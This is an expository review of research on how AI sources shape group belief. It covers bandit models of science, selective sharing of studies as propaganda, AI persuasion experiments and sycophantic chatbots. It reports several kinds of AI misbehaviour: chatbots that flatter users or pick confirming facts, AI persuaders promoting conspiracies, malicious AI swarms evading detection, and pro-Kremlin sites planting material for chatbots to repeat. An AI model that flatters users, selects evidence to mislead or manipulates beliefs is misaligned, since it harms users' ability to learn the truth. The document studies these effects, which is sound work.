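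Douven and Kriegeskorte's urns have the same weakness, because each informant has a single reputation across all subjects. An AI that was right about all but one of the 1,200 claims would become a favourite informant, and its one error would only mean that it didn't gain another ball. Pooling reputations would make people defer to it sooner.

General tests of competence may not reveal the problem either. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports an experiment on versions of GPT-4o trained on corrupted medical data. One trained on corrupted vaccine data scored 78.9% on a general medical exam, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart. Another, trained on corrupted recommendations for medical tests, scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart.

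Testing related topics may be a better way to find an AI's bias. In *Can We Trust a Black-box LLM?* (2026), researchers gave an older model, Llama-2, a bias on one topic and found that it also gave biased answers on neighbouring topics. An auditor could therefore look for clusters of slanted answers without knowing which topic the bias began with. A bias from ordinary training might be narrower than one researchers inserted, and so harder to find this way.

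Keeping a separate trust score for each topic would stop a source's good record in one field from earning it trust in a field where its record is bad, but each score would then rest on fewer results. Denser links among honest inquirers avoid this problem, because they can outweigh a biased AI without anyone having to identify the biased source. This works only if people keep running their own studies of the question the AI gets wrong, and they may be unlikely to do so if it has been right about everything else.

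Comparing those studies with the AI's can also expose the bias. If B's true success rate is 0.55 and the AI reports 0.4, comparing 100 honest trials with 100 of the AI's would show a statistically significant difference slightly more than half the time. A bias of three percentage points was enough to keep Holman and Bruner's doctors from settling on the better drug, but detecting a bias that small half the time would take about 2,100 trials on each side.

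## How can an AI mislead a group with true results?

A biased source risks exposure when someone repeats its studies and gets different results. A strategic source can avoid that risk by sharing genuine studies selectively, because anyone who checks one will find it sound. Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing can convince an audience of the opposite of what the scientists concluded.

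### The tobacco industry's strategy

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* told a mass audience about the growing evidence that smoking causes cancer. The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and decided to counter the findings with other scientific research. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted favourable research and cast doubt on the rest. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later documented that the industry's own researchers had already linked smoking to health risks.

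Some of the research the industry supported was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper, for example, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers found this useful because it gave people another cause to blame.

We can't tell from history alone how much the campaign delayed action on smoking, because smoking was also popular and tobacco companies gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues built their model partly to study the effect of propaganda separately from these other causes.

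### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

The scientists in the model follow the usual bandit rules, and B is the better option. Policy makers update their credences by Bayes' rule but never test anything. Each one hears from some of the scientists, and nobody listens to the policy makers. They start out sceptical of B, with random credences below 0.5.

The propagandist sees every scientist's results. In each round, the propagandist sends all the policy makers every study in which B failed more often than it succeeded, and nothing else. The scientists never hear from the propagandist.

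Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and recorded what policy makers believed once the scientists had correctly settled on B. The policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist, but often became nearly certain that A was better when there was one. They were misled because they treated the propagandist's selection of results as an ordinary sample, even though nobody had falsified or withheld a result.

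Policy makers were harder to mislead when they heard from a larger share of the scientists, when B's advantage was larger and when each study had more trials. Adding scientists often made policy makers easier to mislead if they still heard from the same number of scientists, because the extra scientists produced more misleading studies for the propagandist to forward.

### The tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war between science and industry, and log-odds make it easy to calculate which side wins. Suppose 20 scientists all test B, with ten trials per study and a success probability of p = 0.55. A study averages 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist a policy maker hears from contributes an average of +1.0 net success per round.

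By chance, about 26% of studies have more failures than successes, and these have three more failures on average. The propagandist therefore contributes about −0.79 per round for each scientist in the community, whether or not the policy maker hears from that scientist. For a policy maker who hears from k of the 20 scientists, the average change per round is

k × 1.0 − 20 × 0.79

A policy maker must hear from about 16 of the 20 to avoid a net loss of successes. One who hears from ten loses 5.8 net successes per round. At that rate, a credence of 0.25 falls to about 0.09 after one round and 0.01 after three.

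The same calculation for other settings shows how much depends on the difficulty of the problem:

| B's success rate | Trials per study | Studies that favour A by chance | Scientists (of 20) needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 10 | 28% | Even 20 are too few |
| 0.55 | 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 1 |

When each study has 100 trials instead of ten, misleading studies are half as common but each is about twice as convincing, so the propagandist's effect is still about −0.8 per scientist. The policy maker is much less likely to be misled because each honest study contributes +10 on average instead of +1.

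The calculation also shows why a larger community can be a disadvantage. A policy maker who hears from ten scientists gains 2.1 net successes per round if those ten are the whole community, but loses 5.8 if the community has 20 scientists. If only half the scientists test B, the two opposing effects on the policy maker both halve, and the break-even point stays the same.

### When slow science hurts the public

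Policy makers drift toward whichever side influences them more in each round, and they drift further the longer the debate lasts. Weatherall and colleagues compared scientists on a cycle with scientists in a complete network, who reach consensus faster. When B succeeded 70% of the time and studies had 20 trials, policy makers did better with the slower cycle, because they had more time to learn the truth. When B succeeded 55% of the time and studies had five trials, they did better with the faster network, because the propagandist influenced them more than all 20 scientists together and each extra round moved them further from the truth.

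This complicates the advice to limit links between scientists. The Zollman effect appears when problems are hard and studies are small, and those conditions also favour a propagandist. Sparse links may then help scientists find the truth while making the public less likely to believe it.

### What a careful listener can do

In the basic model, a policy maker who hears about an unfavourable study from both the scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition does make evidence more influential. When they removed the duplicates, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policy makers who heard from many scientists. In the worked example, the propagandist can then add only studies by scientists whom the policy maker doesn't hear from. The break-even point falls from 16 scientists to nine, and the propagandist has no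 effect on a policy maker who hears from all 20.

Knowing how the source selects studies helps even more. Suppose a policy maker hears from no scientists but knows that 20 are testing B and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable study. Any study that doesn't arrive must have had at least five successes in ten. A study has a 74% chance of reaching five if B is better and a 50% chance if B is worse, so each missing study multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.5, as much as seeing two more successes than failures would.

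In an average round, about 15 of the 20 studies don't reach the policy maker, which adds 29 net successes, while the five that do subtract 16. The policy maker therefore still learns from the propagandist, moving towards the truth about two thirds as fast as someone who sees all 20 studies.

A policy maker who knows the selection rule but not the number of studies can still avoid most of the harm. Since the propagandist forwards only bad results, the policy maker learns only from how bad a result is, not from the fact that it is bad. A forwarded study with three successes in ten would normally count as four net failures, but after correcting for the selection it counts as less than one. An average forwarded study has almost no effect. But real propagandists don't announce their rule, and someone who applied the same correction to an honest source would become too favourable to B.

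### Why many tiny studies mislead best

The industry's other method was biased production, which means running genuine studies and publishing only those that favour one side. With this method, adding independent scientists always helps policy makers, because the propagandist does not draw on their work.

Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist with a fixed budget should divide it into the smallest possible studies. Suppose the propagandist can run 50 trials of B per round and publishes only the studies in which B fails more often than it succeeds. A policy maker also hears from all ten scientists, whose results together contribute +10, counted as successes of B minus failures. One study of 50 trials usually favours B and goes unpublished, so it contributes only about −1 on average. Five studies of ten trials contribute about −4. Fifty studies of one trial produce about 22 or 23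 failures, and the propagandist publishes only these, which easily outweigh the scientists' results.

Selective sharing takes even fewer resources. Without it, a propagandist would have to run 20 ten-trial studies, as many as the whole community runs, to match the −15.8 per round from the earlier example. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for fewer, larger studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing.

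A related method is to fund scientists whose honest methods tend to give convenient answers, which Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2019) describes research on drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede heart attacks. Bernard Lown, who first suggested that such drugs might prevent heart attacks, wanted trials to count deaths. Other researchers measured only whether the heartbeat became more regular. Industry funded their studies, in which the drugs looked highly successful. Later trials that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased the risk of dying.

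### The balanced journalist

From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used this rule to demand airtime for research it liked. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. In every round, the journalist shares one study favouring each option, and repeats an old study if no new one favours that option.

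Sharing one favourable and one unfavourable study never made policy makers' beliefs more accurate than sharing two random studies or sharing everything, and it often made them much less accurate. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth, but slowly. With p = 0.55 and ten trials per study, the average favourable study is slightly stronger than the average unfavourable one, so a balanced pair adds about 0.5 net successes on average. Two random studies add 2, and all 20 add 20. Raising a credence from 0.25 to 0.99 takes about 54 rounds of balanced pairs, 14 rounds of random pairs or two rounds of everything.

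By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that answers every disputed question with one study on each side would slow its users' learning, even if nobody intended to mislead them. An AI that picks studies to please its user would distort the sample differently, because different users would see different selections.

### Cheaper favourable results

Tobacco companies had to pay people to search for useful studies and to run new ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show how cheap part of this work has become. They gave AI analysts the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each analyst tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The researchers asked for rigorous analysis and didn't request a particular result.

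The two sides still tended to report opposite effects. On immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The AI analysts disagreed even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses across four questions, and most human reviewers found none in 31 of the 40 they checked. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly reports that the outlook assigned to the AI changed the share of analyses supporting a hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

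This resembles biased production, except that it involves many analyses of one dataset instead of many experiments. The ease of running analyses also makes a new check practical. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents run many reasonable analyses of the same data, then calculating how often these give a result at least as extreme as the published one. When they applied this check to the human teams' immigration results, 13.5% of those results fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. The check gives readers some idea of the results they did not see, which the careful policy maker also had.

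### How persuasive are selected facts?

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard (2025) argue that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to each reader. They also point out that propaganda can work by amplifying true information. They did not measure these effects, and experiments so far support the concern about the volume of propaganda better than the concern about tailoring.

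In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Giving it information about the user added less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiments did not test a campaign that sends different true facts to different communities, which could matter more than tailoring a single conversation to its user.

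*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which AI changed political attitudes more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In the bandit model, a result's influence depends on the data behind it, but these participants seem to have responded largely to the number of claims. This would favour a propagandist with many true but unrepresentative facts.

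Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The participants were also paid, and their original conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention than most political campaigns can count on.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing selective sharing. GPT-4o discussed a conspiracy theory with participants who were unsure about it, arguing either for or against the theory. When the AI argued for the theory and could lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When instructed to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief by 4.6 points. About 6% of its claims were false even then, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of true statements.

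The effect shrank partly because the AI sometimes argued against the theory once it had to be accurate. In conversations where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its effect. In the experiments where the AI could lie, a second conversation that corrected its false claims more than reversed the damage. Correction should work less well against selectively presented true claims, because a fact-checker may find nothing false to correct.

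Persuaders who are free to lie rarely rely only on choosing which facts to present. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders used misleading statements without also using false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. The true figure could be higher, since raters agreed least about which statements were misleading. AI systems can evidently mislead people with mostly true claims, but this does not appear to be their usual method.

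In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that an AI can have instructions to persuade and may present one side selectively. This warning reduced attitude change by about 48% across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue made no detectable further difference.

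In the worked example, if a warning halved the weight that policy makers give the propagandist, the policy makers would need to hear from eight scientists instead of 16. The careful policy maker in the model did better still, but only by knowing the selection rule exactly. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

### Many apparent sources

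AI can also make one source look like many. Suppose two accounts forward the same misleading studies, and a policy maker treats the two reports as independent. The propagandist's effect doubles to about −32 per round, so hearing from all 20 scientists, which adds 20, is no longer enough to offset it. Each further account subtracts another 15.8. A propagandist would want every account to describe the studies differently to hide the duplication.

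*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns about groups of AI agents that could do this. The agents would keep persistent identities, work towards a shared goal, vary their tone and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. They could create an apparent consensus across communities that otherwise have little contact. A swarm could also learn to evade older detection methods, which look for accounts that behave too similarly.

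The technology for much of this exists, but a large effect on public opinion is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, markets and governments respond. They also cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign relied on people. AI could make a similar one cheaper and faster, but it could not so easily solve the problem of reaching people who are paying attention.

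Misled people may also be reluctant to spread their new beliefs. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts before and after talking to an AI that was allowed to invent evidence. Conversations against a conspiracy theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting one had much smaller effects on posting, even with models that strongly changed private belief. If real posting follows the same pattern, a false belief would spread less through a community than the changes in private belief suggest.

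### Material planted for chatbots

A propagandist can also target the AI systems that people consult. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. The sites have few human readers, and Schroeder and colleagues think they are aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models. Much of this material is false, so the network does more than share results selectively, but it too depends on many copies being mistaken for many sources.

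In March 2025, the company NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time, often citing the network's articles. By May, some had stopped citing those sites but still repeated Russian disinformation from other sources. Blocking particular websites therefore solves only part of the problem.

These figures come from questions about claims that NewsGuard already knew to be false, so they don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. NewsGuard, where Sadeghi works, also sells a product meant to prevent such errors. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did well on heavily covered events but worse on obscure ones and in languages with few reliable sources. The tug of war may explain this, since a small number of planted reports can outweigh the honest ones when few honest ones exist.

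### Can an AI that reads everything protect the group?

An AI that reads the whole literature could overcome the policy maker's main weakness, hearing from too few scientists. In the worked example, an AI that finds all 20 studies and removes duplicates leaves a selective sharer with no influence. It could also tell users how many studies exist, so they could judge what a one-sided selection leaves out.

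However, an AI that has all the evidence can still draw unsupported conclusions from it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models collections of truthful posts arranged to suggest rumours that the posts did not establish. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported the officer's death. A model concluded that the officer was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the suggested rumours more than 65% of the time.

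Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote among five runs or had another AI review the five reports. A monitor that looked for direct support in the posts worked better, improving the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. An AI reader therefore needs to check both whether each statement is true and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

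Biased production is harder to counter, because the AI can read only what someone has published. In the earlier example, a propagandist who publishes only the failures from 50 one-trial studies contributes −22.5 per round. That is slightly more than all 20 scientists can offset, so adding up the literature would give the wrong answer.

An AI could notice, though, that such results are too consistent. If one laboratory publishes 22 single-trial studies of B and every trial fails, the chance of this is about 2 in a million even if B is the worse option, with a success rate of 0.45, so selection is a much more likely explanation. A propagandist could make the selection less obvious by running larger studies or publishing a few successes, but both would weaken the propaganda. If every study were publicly registered before its trials began, the AI could detect selection more easily by checking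 which results were missing.

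## When do AI participants split a group into camps?

A group can split into lasting camps even when nobody slants the evidence and everybody sees all of it. *Scientific Polarization* illustrates this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies. But many establishment doctors regard their opponents as quacks, and many of the opponents think industry has swayed the establishment.

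### Distrust between people who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall add this kind of distrust to the bandit model. When an inquirer hears that a colleague got some result E, she isn't sure the report is reliable. Her probability that E really happened is

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

where P(E) is the probability she gave E beforehand, d is the gap between her credence and her colleague's, and m sets how fast trust falls as the gap grows. She then averages the credence she would have if E had happened and the one she would have if it hadn't, weighting them by this probability. With a little algebra, the rule becomes

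new credence = (1 − w) × (credence with full trust) + w × (old credence), where w = min(1, m × d)

Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time and m is 2. A believer with a credence of 0.6 tests B, gets seven successes in ten trials and rises to 0.88. A sceptic with a credence of 0.3 would rise to 0.68 if she fully trusted this result. But the gap between them is 0.3, so w is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the sceptic moves only 40% of the way, to 0.45. The gap is now 0.43, so she will give the believer's next result even less weight.

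A sceptic who started at 0.2 would rise only to 0.27, leaving a gap of 0.61. The sceptic ignores the believer completely once the gap reaches 1/m, which is 0.5 when m = 2. Camps are stable when every believer has a credence above 0.99 and every sceptic is at least 1/m below all of them. With m = 2, anyone below about 0.49 can remain a sceptic permanently. If m is 1 or less, nobody is ever ignored completely and the group eventually agrees, though with m = 1 this took two to three times as long on average as with full trust.

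Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong option. These shares depend on the settings they chose, and they counted even a single permanent holdout as a camp. Greater distrust also left more people with the false belief. Camps last only if some people stop listening entirely, because even a little remaining influence eventually brings everyone together.

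### Confirmation bias can help a group

Distrust depends on who reports a result. Confirmation bias depends on whether the result fits what the listener already believes. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, simulated inquirers who always accept their own results but accept a neighbour's only with probability

λ^t

where λ is how probable they thought that exact result was, and t is their intolerance. If λ is 0.05, they accept the result 22% of the time when t is 0.5 and 5% of the time when t is 1.

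Groups with this bias agreed on the better option more often than unbiased groups in every type of network tested. This is because, much as in the Zollman effect, people who resist discouraging results keep testing an option that others would have dropped. The bias always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically, and it helped little when the problem was easy.

Part of the benefit may come from ignoring colleagues in general. Each study had 1,000 trials, and no exact number of successes near 500 has a probability above about 2.5%. With t = 0.5, inquirers would therefore reject even the most likely result at least 84% of the time, which is similar to cutting most of their links. But Gabriel and O'Connor found the same pattern when inquirers considered only which option a result favoured, so the benefit doesn't depend on using the probability of an exact number of successes.

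The group split when inquirers discarded every result whose probability fell below a fixed cutoff. A strict cutoff produced camps in almost every run and left fewer people with true beliefs, but a lenient one did little harm and often helped slightly.

Other models also find that some bias can help. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, found that it helped simulated agents who learn from one another's actions and rewards. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, modelled people exchanging arguments and found that the effect depended on how strong the bias was in each camp. An AI that strengthened only one camp's bias could therefore have a different effect from one that strengthened everyone's.

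### An AI that supplies the confirmation

A sycophantic AI can produce something like confirmation bias in a user who has none. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example drawn as if that hypothesis were true. The user mistakes the example for one drawn from the world.

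Suppose a user in the bandit model has a credence of 0.6 that B is better, and so has a 0.6 chance of telling the chatbot that B is better and a 0.4 chance of telling it that B is worse. The chatbot then reports trials of B with a success rate of 0.55 if the user said "better" and 0.45 if the user said "worse". Averaged over everything the user might say and see, the user's credence afterwards is still exactly 0.6, because the chatbot's results match what the user expected on average.

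As confirming results accumulate, however, each individual user moves from 0.6 to near certainty that B is better or that it is worse. Batista and Griffiths don't discuss camps, but their equations imply that out of 1,000 such users, about 600 would become convinced that B is better and 400 that it is worse, whichever was true. They would split this way without ever talking to one another.

To test the effect on individuals, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everybody first saw 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers had to be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds an AI based on GPT-5.1 gave them another set. The researchers varied how the AI behaved:

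| How the AI behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sets that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sets that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot therefore had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The confirming AI was supposed to give only sets of numbers that obeyed the true rule, so its choice of sets alone could mislead people. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule.

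In another condition, the AI had instructions to praise the user's thinking but none about which sets to show. In that condition, 11.8% of users found the rule, about twice the percentage with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more than a flattering tone.

The experiment is good evidence that random examples beat confirming ones on this puzzle. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because nobody tried to solve the puzzle without an AI. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. The task was short and had low stakes, and people may hold political or medical beliefs differently from guesses about numbers.

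### Do truthfulness and warnings prevent false certainty?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each side with probability equal to their credence in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the truth, and tells the user about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whichever fact best supports the opinion the user just stated, and invents one if neither does.

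The user starts undecided, believes the chatbot is impartial, and updates by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99% certain of the false answer. This rarely happened with an impartial chatbot but happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies raised the rate significantly.

Requiring the chatbot to report only true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When a user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies therefore tends to push users further from the truth once their credence in the truth falls below about 0.29. In the model, about 15% of its users would eventually become 99% certain of the false answer, compared with 0.8% for an impartial chatbot.

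The chatbot had only two facts to choose from in each round. If it had ten, the chance that at least one supported the false answer would be over 99%. A truthful chatbot that can search the web might therefore confirm a user's view almost as reliably as one that lies.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated warned users, who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how often it is while they learn about the question. Warned users were much less likely to become certain of something false than unwarned users. They were still more likely to do so than users of an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but above 50% they usually noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. Some risk remained even when the chatbot said only true things. Warned users did worse with a chatbot that chose which truths to tell them than with one that made things up, probably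 because selection is harder to detect.

These are simulations of ideal reasoners, so they show that false certainty doesn't require careless thinking. They can't show how often real people become falsely certain. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot, whereas a member of a community might hear from colleagues who have run their own tests.

### An experiment in which AI advice reduced disagreement

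Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that sycophantic advice brought people's choices closer together. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a list of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

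The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann studied was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Even so, it brought the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between them was about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot and 0.22 smaller with it, a reduction of about a fifth. The chatbot also made answers somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart.

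When told to be more sycophantic, the chatbot barely reduced disagreement, and 77% of the considerations it gave supported the person's own leaning. Sycophancy therefore pushes people apart, but at ordinary levels the useful information in the advice outweighed this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have often overlooked the reasons against their own leaning, so hearing even a few can matter.

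They conclude that their evidence should ease worries about sycophantic AI confirming what people already believe. I think that is largely right for everyday advice. But their participants had a full description of the problem before the chatbot helped them think it through. In the number puzzle, the AI supplied all the new data, so users had no other way to discover what it had left out. Someone who asks a chatbot which studies exist on a disputed treatment is in a position closer to that of the puzzle users.

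Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared different kinds of AI examples. Both results could hold if a sycophantic chatbot is better than no chatbot but worse than an impartial one. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the more sycophantic version of their chatbot made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary version did, while apparently improving accuracy less.

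Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities or self-image are at stake. A feedback loop also has much less time to develop in a conversation of about nine messages than in the 100 rounds that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

### A personal assistant for everyone

None of these experiments let users share evidence with one another afterwards. We can add the assistants to the distrust model to see what might happen in a group, but the result is an inference from how people behaved in quite different settings.

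In the earlier example, the believer starts at 0.6 and the sceptic at 0.3, with m = 2. Suppose that before the believer's test, each consults a personal assistant whose confirmation has the same effect as two net results in favour of their own view. The believer rises to 0.77 and the sceptic falls to 0.16. The gap is now 0.61, so the sceptic ignores the believer's seven successes. Without the assistants, the sceptic would have risen to 0.45.

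Suppose instead that the assistants narrow the gap by a fifth, as the advice in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment narrowed the gap in choices. The believer starts at 0.57 and the sceptic at 0.33. After the same seven successes, the sceptic reaches 0.53 and begins testing B too. So whether personal assistants create camps in this model depends on which of the two experimental findings applies to the group's question.

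The split also depends on distrust. If people fully trusted one another's results, a sceptic would need new confirmation every round to resist them. When B succeeds 60% of the time, an honest study of ten trials averages two more successes than failures, so one colleague's study would cancel the assistant's contribution. Several colleagues' studies would usually persuade the sceptic, and a sycophantic assistant would then start confirming the new view.

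An assistant can also be personal without being sycophantic, by tailoring its explanation to what someone finds hard to understand rather than tailoring the evidence to what they want to hear. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw other users' answers, and some also received a message that a language model had tailored to them. As the title indicates, such messages can make people's beliefs more accurate.

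### What simulated populations add

To study how groups split into camps, several researchers have had language models play all the people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI adviser influenced simulated people most when it had their personal profile, while telling it to be agreeable or disagreeable made little difference. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues added 80 AI agents with a fixed opinion to discussions among 200 simulated Reddit users. The share of users against capitalism rose from 2% to 35%, turning a near-consensus into a split, but the share against feminism rose by only half a percentage point.

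Whether AI agents split into camps can depend as much on the language model as on who talks to whom. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) started with half the agents strongly for a position and half strongly against it. Agents based on Llama moved towards agreement with the position unless they talked only to like-minded agents, in which case opinions fragmented. Agents based on Gemma stayed about evenly split, whoever they talked to.

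In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), no population of language models that started out neutral split into camps on its own. Conditions that amplified disagreement could maintain it but never created it. This only partly fits the distrust model, because in that model the gap between two fairly similar inquirers can grow by itself.

Simulated camps can also come from the instructions researchers write. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) simulated American partisans choosing whom to follow. The agents separated almost completely when they had full instructions about their political identities. Removing the instructions about party identification and hostility to the other party made the network much more mixed, but changing the agents' public profiles did not. Simulated populations can therefore help show what a given set of language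 models will do, but they are poor evidence of how often real communities would split.

### One assistant for everyone

A shared assistant could prevent camps by giving everybody the same evidence, but only if people receive the same answers. If two opponents use the same sycophantic chatbot and it confirms both their views, they effectively have two personal assistants.

When the answers really are the same, the group may agree on a mistake. Rodrigo's averaging oracle, for example, could remove the camps without making the average belief more accurate. It could even leave members who started near the truth further from it.

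The evidence that real assistants have this effect is less direct. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. It also warns that assistants tailored to each user's beliefs could erode the common knowledge that public debate depends on. The essay result is about what people wrote with AI help, so it doesn't show that their private beliefs converged or became less accurate.

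O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group could help divided scientists by reviewing the evidence for both sides. An AI might do this job, and their model gives a reason for it to present results without announcing a verdict. With m = 2, a sceptic at 0.2 would give 40% weight to a source that seemed undecided, at 0.5, but would ignore a source at 0.95, even if it had reached that credence by following the evidence. None of the studies described here tested this use of AI, and it would fail if the sceptics distrusted both the AI and the scientists who produced the results.

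## What has happened when AIs joined human groups?

Models rest on assumptions about how people will respond to an AI colleague, and experiments with mixed groups can test those assumptions. In an early experiment in 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis added bots far simpler than language models to groups of people playing a coordination game. The bots acted slightly at random, and the groups coordinated better. According to *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), the randomness helped by keeping groups from getting stuck in arrangements that no small change would improve.

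A coordination game rewards people for agreeing, whatever they agree on. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, warn that findings about one kind of group task may not carry over to another. An AI that helps a group agree may not bring it closer to the truth. Only some of the later experiments measured accuracy.

### Agreement where no answer is right

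Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AIs in 24-member groups from zero to 75%. Each group played 40 rounds. In every round, members paired up at random, and both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, and more similar sentences earned more money. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs, if any, were in their group.

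Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between members' final descriptions, taken over every pair in the group. The last two columns below follow from the numbers of humans and AIs:

| AIs among the 24 members | Agreement compared with the all-human group | Pairs of one human and one AI | Pairs of two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0% higher | 23% | 1% |
| 8 | 23.1% lower | 46% | 10% |
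| 12 | 14.5% lower | 52% | 24% |
| 18 | About 4% higher | 39% | 55% |

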